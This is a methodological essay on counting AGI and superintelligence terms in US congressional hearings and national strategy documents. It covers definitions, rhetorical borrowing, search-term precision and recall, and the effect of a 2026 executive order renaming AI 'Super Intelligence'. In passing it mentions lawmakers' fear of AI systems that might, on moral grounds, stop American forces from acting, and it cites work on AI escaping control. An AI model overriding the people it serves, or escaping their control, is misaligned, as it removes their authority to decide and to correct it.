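# Measuring the spread of AGI language in congressional hearings and national strategy documents

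## What is being measured: words in the record and perceptions of threat

On 25 June 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing on competition with China in artificial intelligence. In his opening statement Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that "China is making an all-out push to dominate AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Later in the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a Republican asks a witness about mistakes Congress could make in "the AGI world", and two more Democrats talk about artificial superintelligence (ASI).

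Krishnamoorthi's sentence shows at least that the term has reached the record of Congress. Whether he expects AGI soon, whether he fears it, and whether Congress will act differently as a result are separate questions, and people who followed the hearing disagreed about them. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, cited the members' questions as evidence of an awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier, though its writer allowed that this might be wishful thinking. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, heard mostly "orchestrated rhetoric" about democracy, authoritarianism and winning, with some excellent questions mixed in. They disagreed about the same words, so more words of the same kind probably would not have settled the disagreement.

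### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary, which matters when counting references to it. Krishnamoorthi defines it as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats the term as too vague for policy, since an AI system could threaten national security but not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every domain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, gave senators a stricter definition in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), where he said it means systems that are better than the best humans at everything, while also faster and cheaper. WPXI's news report *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* applies the word to any model that exceeds human-level intelligence, a much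 lower bar. An official who says "superintelligence" could mean either.

A timeline claim is a statement about when AGI, superintelligence or a comparable capability will arrive. The speaker may well use none of the usual labels. At the June 2025 hearing, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data center, could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the whole AI research process would be automated by the end of 2028.

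Most of the evidence comes from congressional hearings and national strategy documents. A congressional hearing is a formal committee session, usually transcribed, in which members make statements and question witnesses. The transcript includes the words of elected members, executives and researchers, as well as any material read aloud. A national strategy document sets out, in a government's own name, its aims for AI and the steps towards them. The AI Action Plan that the Trump administration issued in July 2025 is a national strategy document in this broad sense. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, distinguishes such a plan, with its short- and medium-term steps, from a comprehensive strategy that would also prepare for AGI or superintelligence. A plan may therefore leave out AGI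 because of its short horizon, in which case the omission reveals little about its drafters' opinions.

Threat perception is an official's or institution's estimate that some actor or development may do serious harm, and how soon. It can be hard to tell which actor or development the estimate is about. Krishnamoorthi continued his sentence with "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us", where "which" could refer to AGI or China. He may have meant AGI, because he had just played a clip from *The Matrix*, in which machines have escaped human control. But much of the rest of his statement concerned the Chinese Communist Party.

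### Five claims of increasing strength

Someone who points to AGI language in official texts might be making any of these claims:

1. The term appears in the record.
2. Officials use it themselves, in their own voice (uptake).
3. They assert that what the term describes is coming.
4. They believe it.
5. Their estimate of the danger changes, and the new estimate guides their decisions.

An invented lawmaker, Representative Hale, shows how each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Hale chairs a hearing where a witness says "AGI" thirty times, which puts the term in the record although she never says it. At the next hearing she asks which agency should prepare for AGI, so she has used the term but asserted nothing about it. In the spring she reads out a staff statement asserting that AGI will arrive by 2029 and that China may build it first. She privately considers the date a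 sales pitch, and reads the statement because her district wants a chip factory. A year later, after long conversations with engineers, she comes to believe the date. But she expects AGI to be something like a very good office program, her view of the danger from China hasn't changed, and she votes as she always has. The last claim would be true only if she came to expect serious harm, or to expect it sooner, and made a different decision as a result, such as moving money from the factory to a testing programme.

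The list is ordered by how much evidence each claim requires. Officials don't have to move through it in that order. Hale, for example, could have come to fear these systems without ever saying "AGI".

Real speakers are harder to classify. Neal Dunn, the Republican who asked about "the AGI world", used the term but asserted very little with it. Krishnamoorthi used it in his own voice and defined it. He asserted that China is trying to dominate AGI, but gave no date by which anyone would succeed. He also said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to comply with human values and human laws, which hints at what he believes. But a legislator can easily announce a bill, and the one he was introducing that day, the No Adversarial AI Act, dealt with federal use of Chinese and Russian models that already existed.

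*What Washington Says About AGI* scored members of Congress on their statements and found roughly 20 who were "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously. It shows how easily an analyst can go from what politicians say to what they believe, since the label describes a state of mind but the evidence is only their statements. The label may be right about most of the 20, but their statements alone aren't enough to tell which ones.

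### Rhetorical borrowing

Rhetorical borrowing means using a term for its effect or convenience, without a matching change in what the speaker believes about the danger. It need not involve lying. Legislators are trying to persuade, and they choose words that are currently persuasive.

Speakers often bring up AGI or superintelligence when they are arguing about public money. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the June 2025 hearing that the first country to reach ASI would likely emerge as the superpower of the century. A few exchanges later he defended clean energy tax credits that a pending budget bill would have all but repealed. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, criticised cuts at the federal standards and cybersecurity agencies before she turned to superintelligence as an existential threat. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes the same pattern outside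 Congress, arguing that the picture of AGI as a geopolitical race serves to justify aggressive investment. Its example is Stargate, the $500 billion infrastructure project that President Trump endorsed.

*What Washington Says About AGI* reports that most members who spoke about AI were thinking about US–China relations, and that the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to be thinking only about that. Some of them may be using "AGI" as a new name for the existing contest with China. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a witness in June 2025, tried to separate the commercial and military race with China, which he thought people understood, from a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". A member can easily say "superintelligence" while worrying only about the contest with China.

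Race talk also serves both sides of the argument over regulation. Congress was then debating a moratorium on state AI laws, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked the witnesses how the lack of one would affect American chances of winning. Clark used his short timeline to argue the opposite, that states should keep the option to act if Congress produced no federal framework. Members also want attention. Each gets five minutes for questions, and an audience will probably remember a film clip longer than a point about export licences. In the executive branch, officials can adopt such language simply out of deference to a superior. Executive Order 14434 of September 2026 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

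A motive for using AGI language does not prove that a speaker merely borrowed it. Someone who sincerely believed that ASI would determine the course of the century would have an excellent reason to want more power plants, so Torres's turn to tax credits is about as consistent with sincerity as with convenience. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether his estimate of the danger had changed, which the transcript cannot establish.

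### Concern without the new words

Perceptions of threat can also change without AGI terms appearing in the record. *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), posted in July 2026, recounts an interview in which the California Democrat said he was "still freaked out by AI" and that it had accelerated much more quickly than he had thought possible. Politicians seldom report a revised estimate that directly. A search for "AGI" or "superintelligence" would miss his remark, as well as that of Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, who told the June 2025 hearing that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Rep. Min's office described an informal gathering in April 2026 at which members voiced fears about AI that were not obviously fears of AGI: government data in chatbots, pornographic deepfakes, and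 AI systems that might, on moral grounds, stop American forces from taking lethal action.

Policy can change the same way. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its opening section gives as its reason that "advanced AI capabilities" strengthen the country and also "introduce new national security considerations". The order asks companies to voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* called this a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. If that reading is right, the administration changed course for reasons it could state without either of the fashionable terms.

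Better-informed officials may use terms like "AGI" less. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises policymakers to watch for specific capabilities (sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research) instead of an AGI threshold. An official who took that advice would say "AGI" less often even as she became more concerned.

Some changes of mind are never expressed in public. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, point out that the Senate released no comprehensive record of them. Any count of words in the public record will miss whatever alarmed or reassured senators there.

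A word count can therefore overstate or understate how threatened members feel. Suppose mentions of AGI in hearings rise from 50 one year to 200 the next. Committees may have invited more AI executives, or members may have found the term useful or become frightened. Any of these could explain the increase, and the count alone can't distinguish between them.

### Why the difference matters for security policy

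A government that fears a rival will soon build AGI may act differently from one that only repeats the claim. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the view that the United States should race assumes, among other things, that some other actor is racing too or soon will. If China has no plan to build AGI rapidly, the urgency disappears. Krishnamoorthi's sentence about China comes close to stating that assumption, so it matters whether the people who repeat it believe it.

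A race to build superintelligence could also lead to war. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states which see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence might risk war to stop it, perhaps judging that they could keep a preemptive attack limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more doubtful. States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars in the past, but policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That complacency may lower the risk of preventive war, but it may also lead states to underestimate the danger of AI that escapes control. Both arguments concern a situation nobody has yet faced. In both, the outcome depends on what leaders believe, so an analyst who mistakes borrowed phrases for fear, or the reverse, will misjudge the risk.

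Borrowed language may itself cause harm. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the mere perception that an adversary is months away from AGI can destabilise relations between states, because rivals will act on rumours. Torres called for AI dominance to be pursued "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", and an official in Beijing who reads that line cannot judge any better than anyone else how seriously he meant it.

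### What each method contributes

Text analysis, the systematic coding and counting of passages, can establish that a term appears, who uses it and what they assert. It covers many speakers over many years, and other researchers can repeat it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, is one example. Process tracing tests a causal explanation of one case by checking for the evidence that each step would leave. For Krishnamoorthi's sentence, a researcher would look for drafts of the statement, the briefings he received beforehand, and signs that he later used political capital on the AGI bill. This method can provide evidence about beliefs and decisions that text analysis alone cannot, but it handles one case at a time and often needs documents that are not released for years.

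## Choosing the terms and removing false matches

The list of search terms should start from meanings, because speakers use different names for the same thing. The aim is to find passages about AGI, superintelligence or when either might arrive, whatever terms they use. At the June 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi said "AGI", Torres said "ASI" and Clark said "powerful AI". A search for "AGI" alone would have missed Clark, who gave a date.

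### Building the list

The analyst first reads a few dozen relevant passages and writes down the terms their speakers used. Transcribers decide how to hyphenate and capitalize spoken terms, so a hearing record may contain "superintelligence", "super-intelligence" or "super intelligence", and the list needs all three. The analyst then searches for each string separately and reads perhaps fifty randomly drawn hits to check for false matches. She fixes the list before counting anything, because adding terms after seeing the trend can bias the result, even unintentionally.

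A list for American texts might look like this:

| Concept | Strings to search | Typical false matches | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | AGI, A.G.I., artificial general intelligence | adjusted gross income | keep if the context concerns AI |
| ASI | ASI, artificial superintelligence, artificial super intelligence | the Italian Space Agency, also "ASI" | keep if the context concerns AI |
| Superintelligence | superintelligence, super-intelligence, super intelligence, superintelligent | the executive branch's label for all AI since 29 September 2026 | code the sense of each hit |
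| Human-level AI | human-level AI, human-level intelligence | human-level performance at one task, such as reading scans | keep if the claim covers most tasks |
| Transformative AI | transformative AI | ordinary praise of a useful product | keep if the speaker means a change on the scale of the industrial revolution |
| Powerful AI | powerful AI | powerful AI chips, powerful AI tools | read every hit |
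| Recursive self-improvement | recursive self-improvement, self-improving AI, automated AI research | repetitive strain injury, if the search includes "RSI" | search for the full phrases only |

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. People who expect this often expect superintelligence to follow. The concept has begun to reach draft legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement to a House bill on frontier models.

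"Transformative AI" and "powerful AI" are the weakest search terms because both can also be ordinary descriptions. Specialists use them as near-synonyms for AGI, often to avoid arguments about what AGI means. But a senator who calls a crop-monitoring program "transformative AI" is probably praising the program rather than referring to AGI.

### What "frontier AI" and "advanced AI" gain and cost

Both phrases usually refer to the most capable current models. Including them catches officials who worry about AI and security but never mention AGI. The White House's legislative framework urges Congress to ensure that agencies can understand the capabilities of frontier models and their implications for national security, Fox News reported. A House discussion draft of June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a whole title on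 "frontier artificial intelligence governance". A search restricted to AGI and superintelligence could miss both passages.

However, many of the extra hits contain no claim about AI that matches human ability. For example, the second section of Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI and security, is headed "Upgrading American Systems for Advanced AI" (Federal Register, 2026). That section begins with cyber defence, and an official can want better-defended government computers without having any opinion on AGI.

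What the phrases refer to also changes over time. A "frontier" model in 2023 was far less capable than one in 2026, so alarm could grow even if the count stayed steady. The count could also rise only because the term became a new regulatory category.

The wider terms can also hide growth in the core terms. Suppose the core terms yield 200 hits a year and the wider ones 3,000. If the core hits double while the wider hits fall by a tenth, the combined total falls from 3,200 to 3,100. It is better to keep the two series separate.

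### "AGI" on a tax return

In Congress, "AGI" also means adjusted gross income, a taxpayer's total income minus certain deductions. It helps determine who qualifies for many credits and benefits, so members and witnesses often say "AGI" when they discuss tax. One long session on a tax bill could contain more uses of "AGI" than a year of hearings on AI.

Some organisations have also used the abbreviation AGI, including the American Geological Institute and Analytical Graphics, Inc., a maker of space software. A search that ignores capitals and word boundaries returns many more false matches, because it also finds the letters inside "imagine", "managing" and "fragile".

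A context rule removes most of these false matches. A simple version keeps a hit if "artificial", "AI" or "superintelligence" appears within a hundred words, and discards it if "income", "taxpayer" or "deduction" appears within ten. The first window has to be wide because some relevant sentences, such as Krishnamoorthi's about China's push to dominate AGI, contain no other word that shows they are about AI.

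Any such rule will make mistakes in both directions. It may keep a witness's description of how the tax authority uses AI to check a filer's AGI, which here means adjusted gross income. It would also discard a member's warning that AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence, will wipe out income tax receipts.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a rule works. Precision is the share of the passages it keeps that are true matches. Recall is the share of all true matches that it keeps.

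Take an invented collection with 1,000 raw hits for "AGI", of which 250 concern AI. With no rule at all, precision is 25%. A context rule keeps 240 hits, and 228 of these concern AI. Then:

- precision = 228 / 240 = 95%
- recall = 228 / 250 = 91%

The rule let through 12 false matches and discarded 22 passages it should have kept. Its total of 240 is close to the true 250 partly because the two kinds of error offset each other.

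Recall is harder to estimate than precision. To check precision, the analyst can read all 240 passages in an afternoon. But the 22 lost passages are scattered among 760 discarded ones, about 3% of the total. If she reads a random 100 of the discarded passages, she should expect to find about three lost ones, but she could easily find one or six. She would estimate recall at about 97% if she found one, and about 83% if she found six. She should therefore read more than 100 of the discarded passages, or report a range for recall.

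The 91% also covers only passages that contain the string "AGI". Suppose another 150 passages in the same collection discuss the idea in other words. Then the rule has found 228 of 400 relevant passages, or 57%. Finding those 150 requires a better term list, because the context rule is applied only to passages that contain "AGI".

Error rates that hold in one year may not hold in the next. Imagine that Congress takes up a large tax bill, and raw hits for "AGI" rise from 1,000 to 3,000 while the number about AI stays at 250. In the first year the rule let through 12 of 750 false matches, or 1.6%. At the same rate it now lets through 44 of 2,750. The published count rises by 13% to 272 passages, solely because of the extra false matches, and precision drops to 84%. Precision and recall therefore need checking in each period, especially any that shows an interesting rise.

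### The Chinese term

Translation can create a false match before the search begins. The Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 combines 通用 ("general-purpose" or "in common use") with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). It is the usual equivalent of "artificial general intelligence", but it can equally describe AI that serves many purposes, as opposed to 专用人工智能, AI built for one.

English separates these ideas more sharply. "General-purpose AI" usually refers to models that already exist and can do many kinds of task; the European Union's AI Act regulates them under that name. "AGI" usually refers to something that doesn't exist yet, or whose existence people dispute. Consider an invented line from a provincial plan, "support the development of 通用人工智能 and its application in manufacturing". A translator could render the term as "AGI", which would mean the local government wants to build human-level machines,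 or as "general-purpose AI", which would mean it wants factories to use tools like chatbots. Both translations are grammatically sound, but the second fits the reference to manufacturing better.

So a count of "AGI" in translated Chinese documents is partly a count of translators' choices. This matters for any claim that Beijing is racing to AGI, including Krishnamoorthi's, if it relies on translated plans. Searching the Chinese text and having readers of Chinese code each use avoids this problem. References to surpassing human intelligence suggest that a passage is about AGI. References to large models, industrial applications and computing infrastructure suggest that it isn't, but they are weaker evidence because a government could want all of them as steps to AGI. The abbreviation "AGI" in Latin letters beside the Chinese phrase shows that the drafters knew the English term, but not what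 they meant by it.

Some uses will remain ambiguous. If 8 of 40 uses clearly mean AGI, 20 clearly mean general-purpose AI and 12 could mean either, the AGI count is between 8 and 20. A single count based on translations would hide that range.

Translation from English can also split one term into two. Kazpravda.kz's *Трамп высказался об использовании термина «сверхинтеллект»*, a Russian-language article from a newspaper in Kazakhstan, renders President Trump's "Super Intelligence" as сверхинтеллект in one paragraph and суперинтеллект in another. Someone counting only one of the Russian words would miss uses of the other, and someone translating them back would probably write "superintelligence" for both.

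### Executive Order 14434

The false match that most distorts recent American data comes from the White House. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). He and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord the same day. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full.

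The instruction requires the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "AI", and forbids it from acknowledging the old terms in any applicable setting. The instruction covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents.

"SI" means the same as "artificial intelligence" in federal law, which 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3) defines as, roughly, any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. The definition can cover something as modest as a program that predicts when a pump will fail. An order of January 2025, which CounselStack reproduces, used the same provision to define "AI". By the government's definitions, an agency that wrote "AI" in 2025 and "SI" in late 2026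 was therefore referring to the same thing.

The order's stated purpose fits poorly with its definition. The first section argues that today's systems increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence", which is a claim about capability, but the definition leaves that claim out.

The order binds executive departments and agencies, but not Congress. It places no obligations on private parties and has no penalty or enforcement provision, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Trump has gone further in public. On 8 October he posted that anyone who said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". In November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).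 The commission did not immediately give details.

The instruction leaves the wording of statutes unchanged, and agencies need not alter earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents. It applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law".

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology assistant, 60 days to send the president proposed legislative language for a definition of SI that reflects the capabilities described in the first section. The period ended on 28 November, and no public report of a proposal seems to have appeared by 4 December. Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be made public, so Kratsios may still have met the deadline.

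Only Congress can change the statutory definition, but the order allows a later presidential action to replace the order's definition of SI. The term's meaning in agency documents could therefore change again without a vote in Congress.

### Why the executive series breaks

An agency's reports might mention AI 2,000 times a quarter and superintelligence, in the older sense, 4 times. If its staff obey the order the next quarter, with no change in their opinions or work, a search for "super intelligence" or "superintelligence" will find 2,004 mentions, about 500 times as many as before. Only 4 of them will use the older sense, which is the one the analyst wants. Executive-branch counts of the phrase from before and after 29 September 2026 therefore cannot be compared.

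The order also affects searches for "human-level AI", "transformative AI", "powerful AI", "frontier AI" and "advanced AI", because agencies must replace "AI". NASA now writes "generative SI" for "generative AI", according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. A search for the old terms would make executive interest in advanced AI appear to collapse in the autumn of 2026. The order doesn't mention AGI, so agencies must decide what to do about "artificial general intelligence".

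New proper names add more hits, because the search will now match every letterhead and job title that contains them. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under his director of national intelligence. The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which quotes the department's release.

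The abbreviation "SI" is even worse, because it already stands for the International System of Units. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal authority on those units, has posted a notice that it is adopting the new term, so its future publications may well use "SI" in both senses.

The change in terms was also gradual. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) explained the president's new term to Defense One readers on 23 September, six days before the order. Agencies then changed at different speeds. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported on 20 October that a State Department cable had extended the wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles. The Navy issued its own memo that week and gave commanders 30 days to review their public material. NASA's four-phase schedule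 runs into December. The National Institutes of Health warned readers that they might see both terms during the transition, according to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*.

A cautious analyst would therefore end the old executive series around 20 September, treat the rest of 2026 as a transition, and start a new series in which people or a tested classifier label the meaning of every hit. She would also use archived copies of web pages. The order does not require agencies to rewrite historical documents, but it covers websites, so a page dated 2024 may now contain a phrase nobody at the agency used that year.

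NASA still permits the technical terms "machine learning", "large language models" and "chatbot", which can serve as a partial check. If their use holds steady in an agency's documents while "super intelligence" jumps, the likely reason is a change of label. This check can fail if staff who dislike the new label start writing "machine learning" to avoid it.

### Comparing agencies with Congress

The order binds agencies but not Congress, so comparing their language offers a rough test of compliance. The measure should be uses of "SI" as a share of all uses of "SI" and "AI" combined. In an invented example, that share rises over three months from 0 to 85% in agency documents and from 0 to 5% in the speech of members of Congress. The 80-point gap suggests that agencies were following an instruction, because a technical advance that persuaded Washington that superintelligence had arrived should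 have changed members' language too.

This measure cannot show what anyone in those agencies believes. An official who writes "SI" may agree with the president, fear the technology, or find the exercise absurd. One NASA employee told Space.com that colleagues called AI "the technology that must not be named", but her agency's documents would still score as fully compliant.

Failure to comply is just as hard to interpret. A month after the order, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported in *एआई की जगह ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’* that tenders from the immigration enforcement agency had begun to mention "SI-powered" surveillance. Researchers at the Pentagon and the national laboratories kept saying "AI" and then correcting themselves, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also slipped. These lapses seem to come from habit rather than dissent.

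They also show that compliance depends on whether people are writing or speaking. Agency reports are written and most of a hearing is spoken, so comparing them directly confuses differences between the branches with differences between writing and speech. It is better to compare agency witnesses' spoken answers with members' spoken questions.

Congress is also an imperfect control group. The Navy's memo, which Simkins (2026) describes in *A ‘super’ rebrand*, expressly covers congressional reports and strategic assessments, so the label will enter the congressional record through agencies. Members can also adopt it voluntarily, to please the president or because they are naming the Super Intelligence Force. Membership is also due to change in January 2027, when Democratic majorities take over both chambers. A rise in members' use of the label after that date could come from new members, the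 label's spread, or real interest in superintelligence.

Some evidence suggests that the older sense survives around Congress. Six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described progressives as drawing a line at "one type of AI". On 18 November, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still listed bans on superintelligence among the proposals with emerging bipartisan support, although such a ban would outlaw spam filters under the executive branch's definition.

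### Detecting a change of meaning

Spelling won't separate the two senses, so the analyst has to look at how people use the word. Some writers already spell the government's label as one word, as in the summary of *AI by any other name?*, Dickey's article for a privacy professionals' association. Transcribers of hearings will do the same.

The most dependable way to check whether a term's meaning has changed is to read samples. The analyst draws, say, 50 hits at random from the months before the suspected change and 50 from the months after, hides the dates, and codes the sense of each. It helps to replace the phrase with "AI" and see whether the claim stays the same. "SI-powered cameras" can become "AI-powered cameras" without changing the claim, so the phrase is only a label. "A ban on superintelligence" becomes "a ban on AI", which is a different and much larger proposal. If 46 of the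 earlier 50 hits have the older sense and only 4 of the later 50 do, the meaning has changed. The sample is large enough to show this because the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 81–97% and 3–19%, don't overlap.

Reading is slow, and someone has to suspect a change in meaning before she knows where to sample. Counting the neighbouring words takes less work and can reveal a possible change. For each hit, a program records the words within five places on either side and compares their frequencies from one month to the next. The older sense tends to appear near words like "ban", "race", "control" and "humanity", while the label appears near "office", "powered", "procurement" and "generative". If "procurement" appears near 2 of 400 hits in one quarter and 60 of 400 in the next, a 30-fold increase, someone should read the passages. Short documents and rare terms make these ratios unstable, so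 a minimum count is sensible.

Contextual word representations do something similar with whole sentences. A language model converts each occurrence of a word into a long list of numbers, a vector, that depends on the sentence around it. "AGI" in a sentence about deductions gets a different vector from "AGI" in a sentence about China. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

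cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine is close to 1 when the two uses are alike. The analyst computes the average distance (1 minus the cosine) between occurrences from before and after a date. She then shuffles the dates a thousand times and recomputes the average each time. If the real distance is 0.31 and no shuffle produces more than 0.12, chance is a poor explanation. She can also let a program group the vectors into clusters, which might separate the tax sense of AGI from the AI sense, or the label from the older sense, without a list of context words.

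The method detects changes in context, which can occur while meaning stays the same. If the Navy begins to publish heavily, for example, the vectors will shift towards words about ships. Comparing periods within the same agency and type of document helps, as does running a control term such as "machine learning" through the same procedure. If the control term has moved as far as "super intelligence", the documents have probably changed more than the word has. The vectors may also respond to spelling and capitals, so replacing every variant with a single placeholder first is useful.

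Some passages remain ambiguous under all of these methods. At a rally in Arizona in mid-October, Trump said that AI needed watching because it might become "too super", according to Kazpravda.kz. He may have been joking about his own label or expressing a real worry about machines that surpass people, so a coder should be allowed to mark the passage "unclear".

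## Counting in congressional hearings: whose words, and out of how many

The count for a hearing depends on which of its texts the analyst searches. A hearing produces several texts, by different authors and in different places, and only some contain what members of Congress said.

### What a hearing record contains

Most hearings begin with opening statements from the chair and the ranking member, who is the senior member of the minority party. The witnesses then summarise written testimony they submitted beforehand. Members question them and can insert articles, letters or reports into the record without reading them aloud. Afterwards members may send further questions, and the witnesses' written answers enter the record weeks or months later.

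The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the printed record of a subcommittee hearing on 17 September 2025, contains what was said at the hearing but not the accompanying documents. Its table of contents refers readers to the House's online document repository for the witnesses' written statements and for a Google article that Representative Eric Burlison inserted. It lists later questions for one witness among documents that "may be available upon request". An analyst who counts "AGI" in the printed record from the Government Publishing Office therefore counts only speech, perhaps without realising it.

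Senate committees post testimony on their websites. The Judiciary Committee's site, for example, has the written testimony of Toner (2024), who told senators that many people at AI companies thought they could achieve their goal of human-level AI within 10 or 20 years, and some thought they could do so within one to three.

Official transcripts usually appear months after a hearing, and sometimes more than a year later. The record of the 17 September hearing has a 2025 imprint, which suggests a delay of at most 15 weeks. Written answers are also slow. At the June 2025 hearing of the House China committee, the chairman gave members a week to submit questions. Clark (2025) submitted his answers, *Questions for the Record*, on 10 September, 11 weeks after he testified.

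This delay can make interest appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose Congress holds 30 AI hearings every quarter and each contains two hits. By the time the analyst counts, the publishing office has released all 30 transcripts from the first quarter, 24 from the second, 15 from the third and 6 from the fourth. Her quarterly totals are 60, 48, 30 and 12. Dividing each total by the number of published hearings gives two hits per hearing in every quarter, which is right as long as the published hearings resemble the missing ones. They may differ, because some committees publish faster than others. She should say what share of each quarter's hearings she has, and leave out quarters where it is low. In December 2026, doing so may well exclude hearings held during the alarm of September.

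Video is available sooner, but captions introduce errors. The blogger thezvi, who based his account of the June 2025 hearing on YouTube video, wrote that the Army had commissioned "lieutenant kernels", which looks like a captioning mistake.

### Tagging each passage

The analyst needs to know who said each passage and in what role. She first removes page headers and line numbers and rejoins the broken lines. In the June 2025 transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP, line numbers interrupt both uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", so a search of the raw file finds neither.

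A program then splits the text at labels such as "Mr. Torres" and looks up each name in the lists of members and witnesses. Every passage gets four tags:

- the speaker's name
- the speaker's role, such as chair, ranking member, other member or witness
- a member's party or a witness's employer
- the kind of text, such as opening statement, question, spoken answer, written testimony, inserted document or later written answer

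*How Are Politicians Informed*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, splits two decades of House transcripts in this way and identifies speakers by last name. Surnames work well most of the time, but a member and a witness can share one, and court reporters make mistakes. In June 2025 Dusty Johnson asked Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network about data centers abroad, and the transcript labels Beall's reply "Mr. Johnson". That reply contains no AGI term, but the same mistake in one of Beall's other answers would have attributed a witness's AGI term to a member. The transcript also twice has "fret" where Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, must have said "threat", which would affect a count of threat language.

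Members' words must be counted separately from witnesses' because only members' words can show that members have taken up the term. A witness who says "AGI" mainly shows that a committee invited someone who uses it. Witnesses also disagree with one another. At the September 2025 hearing, the economist Samuel Hammond said that the leaders of AI companies were "deadly serious" about building AGI, while Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said she was far more skeptical of it. A combined count would not distinguish his uses of the term from hers, or either from the members'.

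Documents inserted into the record also need their own tag. A member may insert a 200-page report on superintelligence without having read it, and that one insertion may add more hits than all her colleagues do in a year.

### Who gets invited

Ban and colleagues assembled data on 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. The chair decides who testifies, although since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. About a quarter of all witnesses came from government agencies, 9% from corporations, and 8% from think tanks and universities.

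The mix of witnesses depends on what the chair wants from the hearing. Committees invite more people from agencies, think tanks and universities when no bill is under consideration, because these witnesses can help them learn about a subject. For a hearing on a bill, they invite more unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose reactions show whether the bill is viable. Committees also hear from fewer agency officials and more outside researchers when the president's party lacks a majority in the chamber.

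Ban and colleagues also found that the share of analytical words in testimony, meaning words associated with reasoning and information, varies with the kind of witness. Agency officials and researchers had the highest shares, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was small, about 32 words in testimony averaging 1,923. They did not look at AGI terms, but "AGI" is a specialist's word, so I expect its use to depend at least as much on the choice of witness.

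This could affect the data from January 2027, when Democratic majorities will face a Republican president. If the old pattern holds, committees will invite fewer agency officials, who now have to say "Super Intelligence", and more researchers, some of whom say "AGI" all the time. The witnesses' vocabulary could then change a lot even if no member changes her mind.

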